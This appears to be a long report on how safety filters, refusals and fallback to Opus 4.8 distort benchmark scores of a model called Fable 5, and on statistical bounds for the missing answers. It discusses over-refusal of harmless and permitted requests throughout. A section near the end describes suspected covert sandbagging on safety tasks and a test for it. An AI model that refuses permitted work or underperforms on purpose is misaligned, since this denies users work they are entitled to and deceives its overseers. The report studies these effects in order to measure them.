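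Fable ranks second on Vals AI's GPQA ranking, with 93.18%, when Opus 4.8's fallback answers are counted, and 94th, with 55.56%, when they are not. The 37.6-point difference comes from questions that Fable refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so Fable refused at least 37.6% of the test. It can't have refused more than 44.4%, because it answered 55.56% correctly itself. Opus 4.8 supplied about two in five of the correct answers behind the higher score.

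Anthropic reports 94.1% for Mythos on the same questions. Compared with that result, Fable's filters lower the score by about 1 point with fallback and 39 points without it. The loss with fallback is so small mainly because the test is too easy. Anthropic considers GPQA Diamond saturated, meaning that the best models already score near the maximum, so handing a question to Opus 4.8 loses very little. A chemist with harder problems would probably lose more from the switch.

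Comparing an outside score for Fable with Anthropic's score for Mythos is risky because testers can get different scores for the same model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Vals AI gave Fable 80.52% and Anthropic gave it 84.3%, though both used Opus 4.8 as the fallback. That difference is as large as the loss Anthropic measured between Mythos and Fable. Similarly, Anthropic scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 83% on this benchmark, while the organisation that maintains the leaderboard got 81% with the same harness and effort setting.

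Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, gives a way to check for this problem. Artificial Analysis scored Fable at 53%, and Anthropic scored Mythos at 59.0% without tools. Only 9% of Fable's questions fell back to Opus 4.8, so for the filters to explain the whole 6-point gap, Mythos would have had to beat Opus 4.8 by about 67 points on those questions. Opus 4.8's own scores suggest a simpler explanation, that Artificial Analysis's test gave both models scores several points lower than Anthropic's did. Anthropic scored Opus 4.8 at 49.8%, while Artificial Analysis put it more than 7 points behind Fable, which means below 46%. Mythos led Opus 4.8 by 9.2 points in Anthropic's results, and Fable led it by more than 7 in Artificial Analysis's, so the filters probably lowered Fable's score by about 2 points or less.

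A model's place in an overall ranking can depend on the scoring rule even if few tasks trigger a fallback. Fable led GPT-5.5 by about 5 points on the Intelligence Index, with fallback to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks. If Opus 4.8 earned roughly the index average on those tasks, its answers contributed about $0.08 \times 64.9 \approx 5$ points, which is the whole lead. This estimate is rough because the index combines tests with different scales. Fable's score on Vals AI's index barely changed when refusals counted as failures, because the filters blocked little of that index.

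Tessl's result shows that a few refusals can reverse the ranking of two models with close scores. On the 917 scenarios that both models completed, Fable scored 92.9 and Opus 4.8 scored 92.0. Fable refused another 26 that Opus 4.8 completed. Counting those as zeros would lower Fable's score to 90.3, and Opus 4.8 would lead by 1.7 points if it did about as well on them as on the rest. Tessl itself pointed out the exclusion and called the quality difference on the shared tasks "inside the noise".

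### The arithmetic of Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam consists of long professional tasks, such as simulating how plastic fills a mould. Experts based the tasks on projects they had completed, and an agent gets up to five hours for each. Fable's overall pass rate, the share of distinct tasks on which it earned full credit, was 22.0%, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The scoring scripts give zero to an agent that produces no output, so without fallback every refusal would have counted as a failure.

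*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* adds a breakdown from the evaluators. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it did entirely by itself and 17.6% of those diverted to Opus 4.8, and it refused about 35% of all tasks. These figures don't fit together. Weighting the two pass rates by 65% and 35% gives

$$0.65 \times 22.8\% + 0.35 \times 17.6\% = 21.0\%,$$

which is 1 point below the reported 22.0%. To reach 22.0%, only about 15% of the tasks could have been diverted.

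The breakdown by untouched and diverted tasks probably comes from a single run and the overall rate from several, although the definition of the overall rate doesn't settle the matter. Sun and colleagues used a public set of 152 tasks, so 1 point is about one and a half tasks. If each task counts once, only one split produces both published rates: 23 passes on 101 untouched tasks and 9 passes on 51 diverted ones. That split puts diverted tasks at 34%, close to the reported 35%, and gives 32 passes in total, or 21.1%. The reported overall rate of 22.0% corresponds to 33.5 passes. Half a pass is possible only if someone averaged repeated runs, and Sun and colleagues did repeat some of Fable's.

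The same counts help in checking whether the diverted tasks were harder. GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of what appear to be the same undiverted tasks (24 of 101) and 24.0% of all tasks, so it did about equally well on the diverted and undiverted groups. Fable's lower pass rate on the diverted tasks therefore seems more likely to come from the switch to Opus 4.8 than from harder tasks. But with only 51 diverted tasks, the margin of error on the 17.6% is about 10 points either way, so a 5-point drop could easily be chance.

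Fable was one pass behind GPT-5.5 on the tasks the filters didn't touch and three behind across the whole benchmark. Without the filters, Fable might have passed a couple more tasks, but this test gives no good reason to think it would have come first.

### How often the filters triggered

Anthropic said at launch that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Evaluators mostly found higher rates, but Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports fallback on only 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, a test of office work.

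| Setting | What was counted | Share refused or diverted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPval-AA | Tasks | 2% |
| Ordinary use | Sessions | Under 5% |
| Intelligence Index | Tasks | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Questions | 9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Trials | 20.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks | About 35% |
| GPQA Diamond, Vals AI | Questions | 38% to 44%, inferred from the scores |
| ProgramBench | Tasks | All |

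These figures can all be true at once. Most people don't spend their day on graduate chemistry or compiled programs, so the average over all sessions will be low. That average is a poor guide to how often a particular user will see fallback. A biologist could see it in nearly every session while the average stays under 5%.

The rate also depends on whether it is counted per task or per request. An agent sends many requests during one task, and a single block is enough to count the task as diverted. If each request had an independent probability $q$ of triggering a filter, the probability of at least one block in $n$ requests would be $1-(1-q)^n$. With $q$ at 0.5% and 50 requests, that is 22%, about the rate on Terminal-Bench. Requests within a real task aren't independent because they share a subject, but long tasks will still tend to show higher rates than single questions.

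Fallback rates also vary within a field. The filters diverted about a fifth of the trials on Terminal-Bench and blocked every task on ProgramBench, though both test programming. The rate on one benchmark is therefore a weak predictor of the rate on another.

### The July re-release

Anthropic suspended access to both models after the launch and later restored it, with an additional cybersecurity filter on Fable. Outsiders could then test the same model before and after a filter was added, which they could not do in June.

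In June, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported scores of 65.5% for Fable and 45.3% for Opus 4.8, its fallback model, on that software engineering benchmark. After the re-release, Mercor measured Fable at 54.8%, which means the extra filter had removed more than half of its lead over Opus 4.8.

The drop on APEX-SWE is surprisingly large for a fallback to Opus 4.8. If the filter diverted a random share of tasks and Opus 4.8 performed as usual on them, each diverted task would lose about 20 points on average, so an overall loss of 10.7 points would mean diverting roughly half the benchmark. Either the filter triggered that often, or it triggered on tasks where Fable's advantage was much greater than 20 points, or the switch itself lowered performance. The same explanations are possible for the Terminal-Bench results, and counting the fallbacks on each task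 would help to distinguish them.

Nearly all of the loss came from debugging with records of running systems. Mercor wrote that the re-release "seems to struggle with diagnosis, as opposed to construction". That describes the product fairly, but it may not be true of the model itself. A new filter is a much more likely cause than a sudden loss of skill in reading logs, because this kind of debugging can resemble an intruder looking around a network.

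The June figures also come from a service that already had filters. Assuming nothing else changed between the two releases, the 10.7-point loss therefore comes from adding one more filter. All of Fable's safeguards together could lower the score on this benchmark by more.

### Scoring the product or the model

*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* argues for scoring the product because buyers need to know how much of the model's capability they will receive. By that standard, fallback answers should count.

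Claude Fable 5 is available through more than one product, and its practical score on GPQA Diamond depends on which one a person uses. The score is 55.56% for a developer who uses the API with its default settings and 93.18% for someone who uses the app. An evaluator who wants to describe the user's experience therefore has to choose which users to describe.

Buyers can also use Opus 4.8 directly, which costs half as much per token as Fable. As delivered, Fable scored 1.6 points higher than Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench and nearly 11 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, where it came within 0.3 points of Mythos. A programmer whose work rarely triggers the filters has good reason to pay more for Fable, while a chemist whose questions mostly go to Opus 4.8 anyway has very little.

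The case for scoring the model itself is strongest for people who aren't deciding what to buy. A score that combines two models' work wouldn't clearly show a researcher how fast AI is improving. Someone assessing the danger of stolen weights needs to know what the model can do without filters. For both purposes, the Mythos scores are suitable but Fable's as-delivered scores are not.

Product scores also go out of date faster, because a company can change a filter without changing the model's name. Fable lost 10.7 points on APEX-SWE from such a change. Its successor, Fable 5.1, moved in the other direction. Kryukov and Petrov (*Agents on Rails*, 2026) tested it on web programming in September and noted that "it does security work now". This is a reason to date a product score, but hardly a reason not to publish one, since today's users are affected by today's filters.

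Anthropic measured Fable's capabilities by testing Mythos, so The Batch's article goes too far when it concludes that the safeguards have made direct measurement "impossible". But the companies ranking Fable couldn't repeat those measurements, so every estimate of how much the filters reduced Fable's performance at launch depends on a baseline from Anthropic, which built the filters. Nothing suggests that the baseline is wrong, and Anthropic published the losses along with the gains on the four shared tests. But a buyer can't check the baseline, and it doesn't cover the subjects where Fable fell back most.

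Even with full access to Mythos, comparing it with Fable couldn't show whether refusal training weakened the model, because both went through the same training. A comparison with an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, which didn't have the training to avoid harm, could help. Anthropic used this snapshot in some of its tests of biological and chemical risk. It expected the snapshot's dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar to those of the final Mythos 5, but did not compare the two directly.

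## Detecting and recording refusals, blocks and hidden underperformance

All of these scores depend on sorting the replies correctly into answers, refusals and blocks, and that sorting has its own errors. Some losses involve no refusal, because the model gives a worse answer instead.

### How a block reaches the harness

Providers signal blocks in different ways. Anthropic's API puts "refusal" in the stop reason field, which explains why the text ended. OpenAI and xAI return stock sentences, which Wintermute and colleagues searched for in their logs. Microsoft's Azure service returns an HTTP 400 error, the web's general code for a bad request. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) records this error as a refusal and flags that the provider's filter caused it.

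An error can mean that a filter blocked the prompt or that something broke on the server. In *Code as a Weapon* (2026), researchers asked several models to label prompts, some of which requested malicious code, and got 131 errors from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Harmless requests sent in the same period went through in under a second, so the connection was working. The researchers concluded that a content filter had stopped 123 of the prompts.

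Eisner logged connection faults separately from filter blocks in the logic-puzzle test. Kimi K3 lost 157 of its 600 attempts to connection faults and none to filters, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost 155 to filters and none to faults. If the log had recorded only "no answer", the two models would have looked equally cautious.

A test harness needs to record fallback separately. According to Anthropic, developers who turn on automatic fallback in the API can see it in the response object, the structured data that comes with the text. A harness that saves only the text will lose the record of fallback.

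### Rules for sorting the replies

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a full procedure for sorting replies to its 542 biology prompts, of which a public model should refuse 398 and answer 144. A reply counts as a refusal if the stop reason shows a refusal or a content filter. Otherwise, three language models from different companies vote on whether the text contains the specific content the user asked for. If there is no text, they judge the model's reasoning instead. If there is no reasoning either, the reply counts as a refusal.

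Marshall and colleagues ran the test in Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK government, which handled retries and interrupted runs. They used their own rule for refusals, so a reader could not work out how they counted blocks from the name of the harness alone. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses prompts from the same benchmark but counts every empty reply as a refusal without sending it to the jury. If a model works out an answer in its reasoning and then returns nothing, Marshall and colleagues could count that as an answer, while the Beam report counts it as a refusal.

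Some harnesses can't record refusals on multiple-choice tests because they compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options without having it generate a reply.

A harness may resend a blocked item instead of dropping it or scoring it zero. Retrying makes sense after a lost connection, but retrying after a block can make a filter look more lenient than it is. If a filter blocks a prompt 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, a harness that tries up to five times will record a block in only $0.8^5$, or about 33%, of cases.

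Real filters can be inconsistent too. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), models played a guessing game about as many as 1,024 encyclopedia abstracts at once. The filter used by Moonshot, the provider of Kimi K3, let one prompt through twice and then blocked it ten times in a row. The error did not identify the passage that caused the block, so the researchers repeatedly split the prompt to find it. They counted a section as blocked after one block, but as passing only after three passes in a row.

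### Matching phrases

If a refusal arrives as ordinary text, the easiest way to find it is to search for phrases such as "I can't". This works well for models that always refuse in the same words. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 72% of the 144 refusals GPT-4o gave without a reason were identical. Newer models vary their wording more and explain themselves, so a fixed list of phrases is less likely to match their refusals.

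Weidener and colleagues compared a phrase search with a panel of three model judges on 150 prompts. The two methods agreed in 97.3% of cases on whether the model had refused. In all four disagreements, the phrase search had missed a hedged refusal.

Even a few errors can matter. In the original 100-item example, the safer model gets 68 items right and 12 wrong, and refuses 20.

| What the detector does | Refusals recorded | Answered-only score | Refusal-as-failure score |
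| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finds exactly the 20 refusals | 20 | 85% | 68% |
| Misses 5 refusals | 15 | 80% | 68% |
| Finds all 20 and flags 5 wrong answers as well | 25 | 91% | 68% |

The answered-only score changes by 11 points because the detector determines how many responses count in its denominator. The refusal-as-failure score stays the same because refusals and wrong answers both score zero. It would change only if the detector mistook correct answers for refusals.

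### A disparity that filtering hid

In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Afifah Kashif and three colleagues tested how excluding refusals affects a bias audit. They gave three small open models, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, prompts about American or North Korean people with mental health conditions. Half the prompts asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting a room to the person. The other half asked what action to take, for example on housing assistance. Each half produced 360 replies.

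A standard phrase filter removed 158 replies, and the researchers counted 154 of them as refusals. They checked the doubtful matches by hand but accepted 90 replies that opened with a refusal phrase without checking them, because every such match in the other half had been a refusal. All 154 refusals came from Llama 3.1. On the questions about feelings, it refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones, a ratio of 2.15. On the questions about actions, it refused 58 North Korean prompts and 33 American ones, again out of 60 each, a ratio of 1.76.

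An audit that discards refusals misses this difference. The researchers therefore put the refusals back and scored all the replies with seven tools: two dictionaries of biased or hurtful words, a trained toxicity classifier, and four language models acting as judges. For the questions about feelings, the table shows four of these tools' bias ratings for replies about North Koreans relative to those about Americans.

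| Tool | Ratio without refusals | Ratio with refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias-Lexicon (dictionary) | 2.16 | 1.95 |
| HurtLex (dictionary) | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 as judge | 2.38 | 2.03 |
| Mistral as judge | 4.96 | 3.78 |

Including the refusals made the model look less biased against the group it refused more often, because "I can't assist with that" contains nothing offensive. HurtLex was the exception only because it split "can't" into "can" and "t", and its list of hurtful words included "can". Without that entry, its ratio with refusals was 0.77. The toxicity classifier flagged no refusals, and the two Gemma judges flagged most replies of every kind.

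Each tool checks one reply at a time, so even a more accurate judge would miss a difference in refusal rates between groups. To find it, an evaluator has to count refusals for each group separately. The same is true of a capability benchmark, where marking each answer correctly doesn't show whose questions went unanswered.

A mismatched apostrophe in the filter nearly hid part of the disparity. Twenty of Llama's refusals of North Korean prompts used a curly apostrophe in "can't", but the search pattern had a straight one. Counting those 20 as answers lowered the number of refusals from 58 to 38 and the ratio from 1.76 to 1.15, which most readers would probably take for a minor difference.

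These results show that filtering can hide a large disparity, but not how often it does. They come from one small model, and North Korean prompts may trigger caution about sanctions rather than prejudice about nationality.

### Soft refusals and partial answers

Many replies neither refuse outright nor do the task. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested two open models on continuing Wikipedia sentence fragments for users who stated their race or nationality, or who wrote in different dialects. Of the 1,743 replies that failed to comply, only 38 were explicit refusals. The other 1,705 were what Haq and Saldías call soft refusals, such as asking the user to "provide the full prompt". All 1,743 came from Gemma 3, so its refusal rate was 0.3% counting only explicit refusals and about 13% counting both kinds.

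It is debatable whether the larger figure measures a safety effect. A fragment such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of" looks like a prompt cut off by mistake, so confusion about the format could explain much of the total. But Haq and Saldías point out that the same fragment often got an answer for one user profile and not for another. The profile of a Black user drew 630 soft refusals, while the matching White and Singaporean profiles drew 848 combined. These profiles differed by only one word, so confusion about the format can't easily explain the gap.

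Weidener and colleagues used a five-level scale, from full compliance to no usable response. Across their 19 models, 30.2% of replies were direct or indirect refusals. Adding unusable replies and partial compliance raised the total to 47.3%. The choice of definition barely changed the ranking of the models, but it greatly changed the measured rate for some of them. On the most sensitive prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused directly only 6.4% of the time, while 64.3% of its replies gave partial help with caveats. A yes-or-no refusal count would miss most of the reduced help that a researcher using that model would notice.

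A phrase search can also mistake a disclaimer for a refusal. In the North Korean study, 28 of 160 replies about Americans began by noting that the writer was an AI but still answered the question, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans. *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of dangerous biomedical advice, scores such replies on the information they reveal, regardless of how they open. This rule is also better for capability tests, because an opening apology doesn't make a correct answer wrong.

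### When judges disagree

Model judges handle varied wording better than phrase lists, but each judge has its own threshold. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B judge replies from 21 open models. The two judges' estimates of how often models refused harmless prompts were almost perfectly correlated ($r = 0.990$), but their estimates of how often models complied harmfully were correlated much less closely ($r = 0.356$). For Llama 3.1 8B, the harmful compliance rate was 0.11% under one judge and 1.12% under the other. The judges disagreed mainly over replies with partial disclaimers or indirect help.

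This is fairly encouraging for measuring capability loss, because that measurement depends more on spotting refusals than on judging harm. But two judges can agree on a model's refusal rate while flagging somewhat different items, and a common-items score is only accurate if the right items are flagged. Agreement on individual replies was high but not perfect, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.847, where 1 is complete agreement and the score corrects for agreement by chance.

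One of the researchers also checked 50 disputed cases and agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. These counts can't both be right if all three used the same labels, because the researcher could agree with only one judge in each disputed case. The researcher may have used broader categories than the judges.

Weidener and colleagues report that their three judges each chose a different label for only 2% of replies (257 cases). Because the final label was some kind of refusal in 256 of these, they conclude that the judges disagreed only about the kind. This doesn't follow, because only two of the five labels describe compliance, so three different labels must include at least one refusal or unusable reply, and the rule for ties picked the most restrictive label. Some judges may have seen an answer where others saw a refusal. With so few cases, the overall rates would hardly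 change.

Filters can also block the model acting as judge. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, the judge was Claude Opus 4.8, and its provider's filter blocked five of the examples meant to check its accuracy, which involved weapons, violent crime and the abuse of code tools. Such blocks remove judgements on the most sensitive material first, so the judge's measured accuracy may not apply to that material.

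### The model or the access route

The 123 prompts blocked for gpt-oss-120b show why the source of a block matters. The researchers used the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, and concluded that the host's filter had stopped the prompts. Of the 123, 115 came from a single set of 520 harmful requests. Anyone can download gpt-oss-120b and run it without a filter, so a table that listed these blocks as the model's refusals would attribute the host's policy to the model, and that policy could change at any time.

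With closed models, outsiders usually have to infer where a refusal came from. Weidener and colleagues found that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's four models as for the others, after adjusting for task type and risk level. The 95% interval, which allows for the small number of models, is wide, from about 6 to 78. They attribute the difference to Anthropic's whole access route, meaning the model plus any filters around it, rather than to the models' weights alone.

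Part of their evidence is that 99.8% of the Anthropic refusals carried the same reason, "safety policy". This is weaker than it sounds, because they automatically gave that label to some filtered replies without showing them to the judges. Their test of different system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's request, is more persuasive. Changing the system prompt moved the refusal rates of two Claude models by at most 6.7 points, but those of three other companies' models by 27 to 87 points. A filter that reacts mainly to the request would produce steadier rates like Claude's, but a firmly trained model might too.

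The source of a refusal makes little difference to a customer, but it matters to a researcher because it affects whether a different host or harness could recover the answer. The different refusal rates under Pi and Claude Code suggest this.

### Refusal rates that change within weeks

Marshall and colleagues tested a set of models in spring 2026 and retested four of them on July 2 with the same prompts and grading. On prompts that models should refuse, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose by 28 points, GPT-5.5's fell by 15, Grok 4.20's fell by 12, and Claude Opus 4.8's held steady. API blocks made up almost none of Gemini's refusals in the spring but almost all of them in July, so Google had probably added or tightened a filter. On harmless prompts, all four models stayed within about 2 points of their earlier scores.

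The biosecurity organisation behind the benchmark now repeats it regularly. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports these changes:

| Model | Prompts | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Harmless or near the boundary, answered | 37.3% (October 29) | 56.7% (November 5) |
| Grok 4.7 | High-risk, refused | 88.5% (early October) | About 80% (early November) |

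SecureBio traced both changes to the number of blocks at the API. In one week, Opus 5.5 began answering roughly 28 more of the 144 harmless prompts, while its refusal rate on dangerous ones stayed near 99%. Most other models were stable over the month, but two teams testing Opus 5.5 on biology a week apart could correctly report very different losses in capability.

### Losses that leave no refusal

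Fable 5 launched with one safeguard that no refusal detector could have found. It applied to requests about developing frontier AI models, such as building the systems that train them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original system card, which stated that the safeguard would be invisible to users and would make Fable less effective rather than switch them to another model. Its methods included altering the prompt and using steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

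A weakened answer looks like any other answer, so it isn't counted as a refusal. Suppose the 20 sensitive items in the filter-and-fallback example concern AI development, and a hidden safeguard lowers the number the safer model gets right from 6 to 2. The model then answers all 100 items and gets 70 right. Its answered-only, refusal-as-failure and as-delivered scores are all 70%, and its refusal rate is zero. Evaluators could detect the loss of 4 correct answers only by comparing this result with a run with the safeguard off, which scores 74%. Outside evaluators without access to Mythos 5 could not have made that comparison.

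Anthropic explained why it hid the safeguard in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can target requests more narrowly and cause very few false alarms. A narrow hidden safeguard may indeed spoil fewer answers in total than a broad visible one. But users whose answers it did spoil would not have known to look elsewhere, and nobody outside the company could have measured the loss.

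After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason. On June 11, it rewrote the system card's description of the safeguard and noted the change in the changelog. Someone who checks an early Fable score on AI-development tasks against the current card could easily assume that any intervention had been visible.

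### Covert underperformance

A model can also underperform without a safeguard designed to make it do so. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". The newsletter Transformer highlighted this admission in September 2026. It also quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI and was "very worried" that Astra was already sandbagging on safety-related tasks it didn't like, though this was his suspicion rather than a measurement.

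A refusal rate can't show whether such a suspicion is right, but matched tasks might. Suppose an evaluator gives a model the same coding tasks, described once as safety research and once as research to make AI more capable. The model attempts every task and completes 40% of the graded items under the capability description but only 30% under the safety description.

In this invented case, the model loses a quarter of its output on safety work while its refusal rate stays at zero. The evaluator can see the loss only by comparing two scores. Running another model on the same pairs would help check the test. If that model did equally well under both descriptions, the safety wording probably didn't make the tasks harder.

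Even if the gap were clear, the evaluator would not know its cause. Safety training might have made the model hold back on work that resembles misuse, or some other part of its training might be responsible. The lost 10 points would count as capability lost to safety measures only if the evaluator could trace them to such a measure.

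## What can be concluded when refused answers are never seen

Outside evaluators usually can't turn a model's safeguards off, so they never see how it would have answered the questions it refused. They can still work out a range for the missing score. The range is widest if they assume nothing about those answers. Each added assumption narrows it, but if an assumption is false, the true score may lie outside the range.

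### Worst-case bounds

In the original 100-item example, the safer model answered 80 items, got 68 of them right and refused 20. If it had answered those 20 as well, its score on the whole benchmark would have been between 68% (all wrong) and 88% (all right). The original model scored 80%, so the effect on capability is between a loss of 12 points and a gain of 8.

Statisticians call these worst-case bounds, or Manski bounds after the economist Charles Manski. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, derive them for customer ratings, which people with extreme opinions are the most likely to leave. For items marked right or wrong, with $r$ as the share refused and $p_{1A}$ as the safer model's accuracy on the items it answers, the bounds are

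$$(1-r)\,p_{1A} \;\le\; \text{score if the model answered everything} \;\le\; (1-r)\,p_{1A} + r.$$

The range is as wide as the refusal rate, here 20 points. It is "sharp", meaning that every score inside it is consistent with the answers the evaluator has seen, so no analysis of those answers can narrow it without a further assumption. The lower end is the refusal-as-failure score, so even a reader who thinks that score is an unfair estimate can use it as a floor.

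If both models refuse items, the uncertainty in their two scores adds up when they are compared. Models X and Y in the earlier example each refused 30 of 100 items, and X got 47 right while Y got 55 right. X's full score could be anywhere from 47% to 77%, and Y's from 55% to 85%. Y could therefore be anywhere from 22 points behind X to 38 points ahead.

In the original example, a mild assumption is enough to show that the safer model lost some capability. Suppose the safety training did not make the model better at the 20 sensitive items, of which the original model got 8 right. The safer model's score then can't exceed 76%, so the loss is between 4 and 12 points. This assumption is usually plausible, but training does sometimes raise scores, so it needs to be stated.

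### Tipping points

A tipping-point analysis finds what the missing answers would have to be to overturn a conclusion. White, Joseph and Best (2017), in *A causal modelling framework for reference-based imputation and tipping point analysis*, use it for drug trials that don't follow patients who stop their treatment. Analysts must assume how much of the drug's benefit lasts after a patient stops. They vary that assumption until the trial's main conclusion no longer holds, then judge whether the assumption at that point is believable.

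For a benchmark, the unknown is the share of refused items that the safer model would have got right. With $p_0$ as the original model's overall accuracy, the cost is zero if this share equals

$$h^* = \frac{p_0 - (1-r)\,p_{1A}}{r} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{0.20} = 0.60,$$

or 12 of the 20 items. The original model got only 8. Anyone who claims that the training cost nothing therefore has to believe that it made the model much better at the questions it now refuses, while making it worse at ordinary ones. That is possible but hard to believe.

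The claim that the loss is no more than 8 points is much easier to defend. It requires a score of at least 72%, which the safer model would reach by getting only 4 of the 20 refused items right, half as many as the original model did. In the version of the example with a filter, the safer model got 6 right with the filter off, which would support this claim but not the first.

### Trimming when only the totals are public

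Sometimes a developer publishes only two totals. For example, the original model got 80 of 100 items right, and the safer model got 68 of 80 right and refused the other 20. To find how much accuracy the safety measure removed on the 80 items both models answered, a reader needs both models' scores on those items. The safer model scored 85%, but the original model's score is unknown because the totals don't show how many of its correct answers were on the 20 items the safer model refused.

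Lee (2009), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, worked out bounds for this kind of problem while studying Job Corps, a large US job training programme. Researchers observe wages only for people who have jobs, and training may help people get jobs. If it does, the employed trainees include some who would otherwise have been out of work, and researchers can't tell which ones. Lee's procedure removes their share of the employed trainees from the top of the wage distribution to get the lower bound, and from the bottom to get the upper bound. *Bounds with Multilayered Sample Selection* (2024) relates this to earlier work by Joel Horowitz and Manski on mixtures, which finds how high or low the average of one group could be when it is observed only mixed with another.

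The original model's 100 results are a mixture of this kind, with 80 results on common items and 20 on items that the safer model refused. Trimming 20 results from either end gives the bounds:

| Results removed from the original model's total | Original model, remaining 80 items | Safer model, same 80 items | Cost on common items (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 correct answers | 60 / 80 (75%) | 85% | −10 |
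| 20 wrong answers | 80 / 80 (100%) | 85% | 15 |

The true cost in the example is 5 points, in a range that runs from a 10-point gain to a 15-point loss.

Trimming requires that the safety intervention only adds refusals, meaning the original model would answer every item the safer model answers. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) calls this condition monotonicity. It holds here because the original model refused nothing. It could easily fail if we compared two companies' models, or two versions of a filter where the newer one blocks some new topics and unblocks some old ones. Refusals that vary at random between runs also break the strict form of the condition. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) replaces the strict form with a weaker, probabilistic one.

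Results by topic can narrow the range. *Generalized Lee Bounds* explains that researchers can trim separately within groups of similar cases, and that this never makes the bounds wider than the basic ones. In the example, suppose the developer adds a row to its results table to report ordinary and sensitive items separately. The safer model answered all 80 ordinary items, so nothing needs trimming from that group, and it answered none of the sensitive ones. The capability loss on common items is then exactly 5 points, rather than somewhere in a 25-point range.

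Trimming becomes useless when a model refuses nearly everything. Fable 5 answered 7 of the 1,122 RareBench cases. Any other model that got at least 7 cases right and at least 7 wrong overall could have scored anything from 0% to 100% on the 7 that Fable 5 answered.

### Reweighting by topic and difficulty

Reweighting gives a single estimate instead of a range, so it needs a stronger assumption. Within each group of items, the refused ones must be no harder or easier for the model than the ones it answered. This assumption is often hard to believe when items are grouped only by topic.

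In an earlier version of the example, a filter blocked half of the 20 sensitive items and the safer model got 3 of the other 10 right. Reweighting by topic put its full score at 74%. Suppose the original model got 6 of the 10 unblocked items right but only 2 of the blocked ones. The blocked items were harder, so the safer model would probably have got fewer than 3 of them right. An evaluator can allow for this difference in difficulty by also grouping the sensitive items by whether the original model got them right.

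| Sensitive items | Total | Unblocked | Safer model correct | Estimate for the whole group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model right | 8 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Original model wrong | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 20 | 10 | 3 | 4 |

The estimate for the sensitive items falls from 6 correct to 4, and the full score falls from 74% to 72%, so the loss in capability rises from 6 percentage points to 8.

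These estimates rest on only ten answers. Finer groups make the assumption more plausible but leave fewer answers in each group. If a group has no answers, the evaluator has to go back to worst-case bounds for it.

Chen and colleagues propose narrowing worst-case bounds with a helper signal, such as a language model's reading of a customer's chat transcript when the customer left no rating. The signal can be inaccurate, but once the true outcome and any recorded characteristics are known, it must carry no further information about whether the outcome is missing. In experiments on real customer-service dialogues with partly simulated data, the signals narrowed the bounds by about 89%.

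An evaluator could try using other models' answers to the refused questions as the signal. I expect the condition to fail often, because filters select by subject and models do worse on some subjects than others. Other models' failure on a question would then be evidence about its subject, and so about whether a filter blocked it.

### Item-response models

Exam designers have a more systematic way to handle difficulty. An item-response model gives every question its own difficulty instead of sorting questions into groups. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, use a standard version in which the probability that model $i$ answers item $j$ correctly is

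$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_j\theta_i + b_j)}}.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is how easy the item is, and $a_j$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Researchers estimate all three together from the results of many models, so they can estimate a model's ability from whichever items it answered. For Models X and Y, this would give X credit for answering more of the hard items.

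The same formula can predict how many of the refused items the safer model would have answered correctly. For simplicity, this example assumes that the items within each group are equally hard and that $a_j$ is 1 throughout. On ordinary items, the original model's odds of being right are 9 to 1 and the safer model's are about 5.7 to 1, a drop of 37%. On sensitive items, the original model's odds are 8 to 12, or 0.67. Reducing these by 37% gives 0.42, or a 30% chance of being right. The safer model would get about 6 of the 20 refused items right and score 74% overall.

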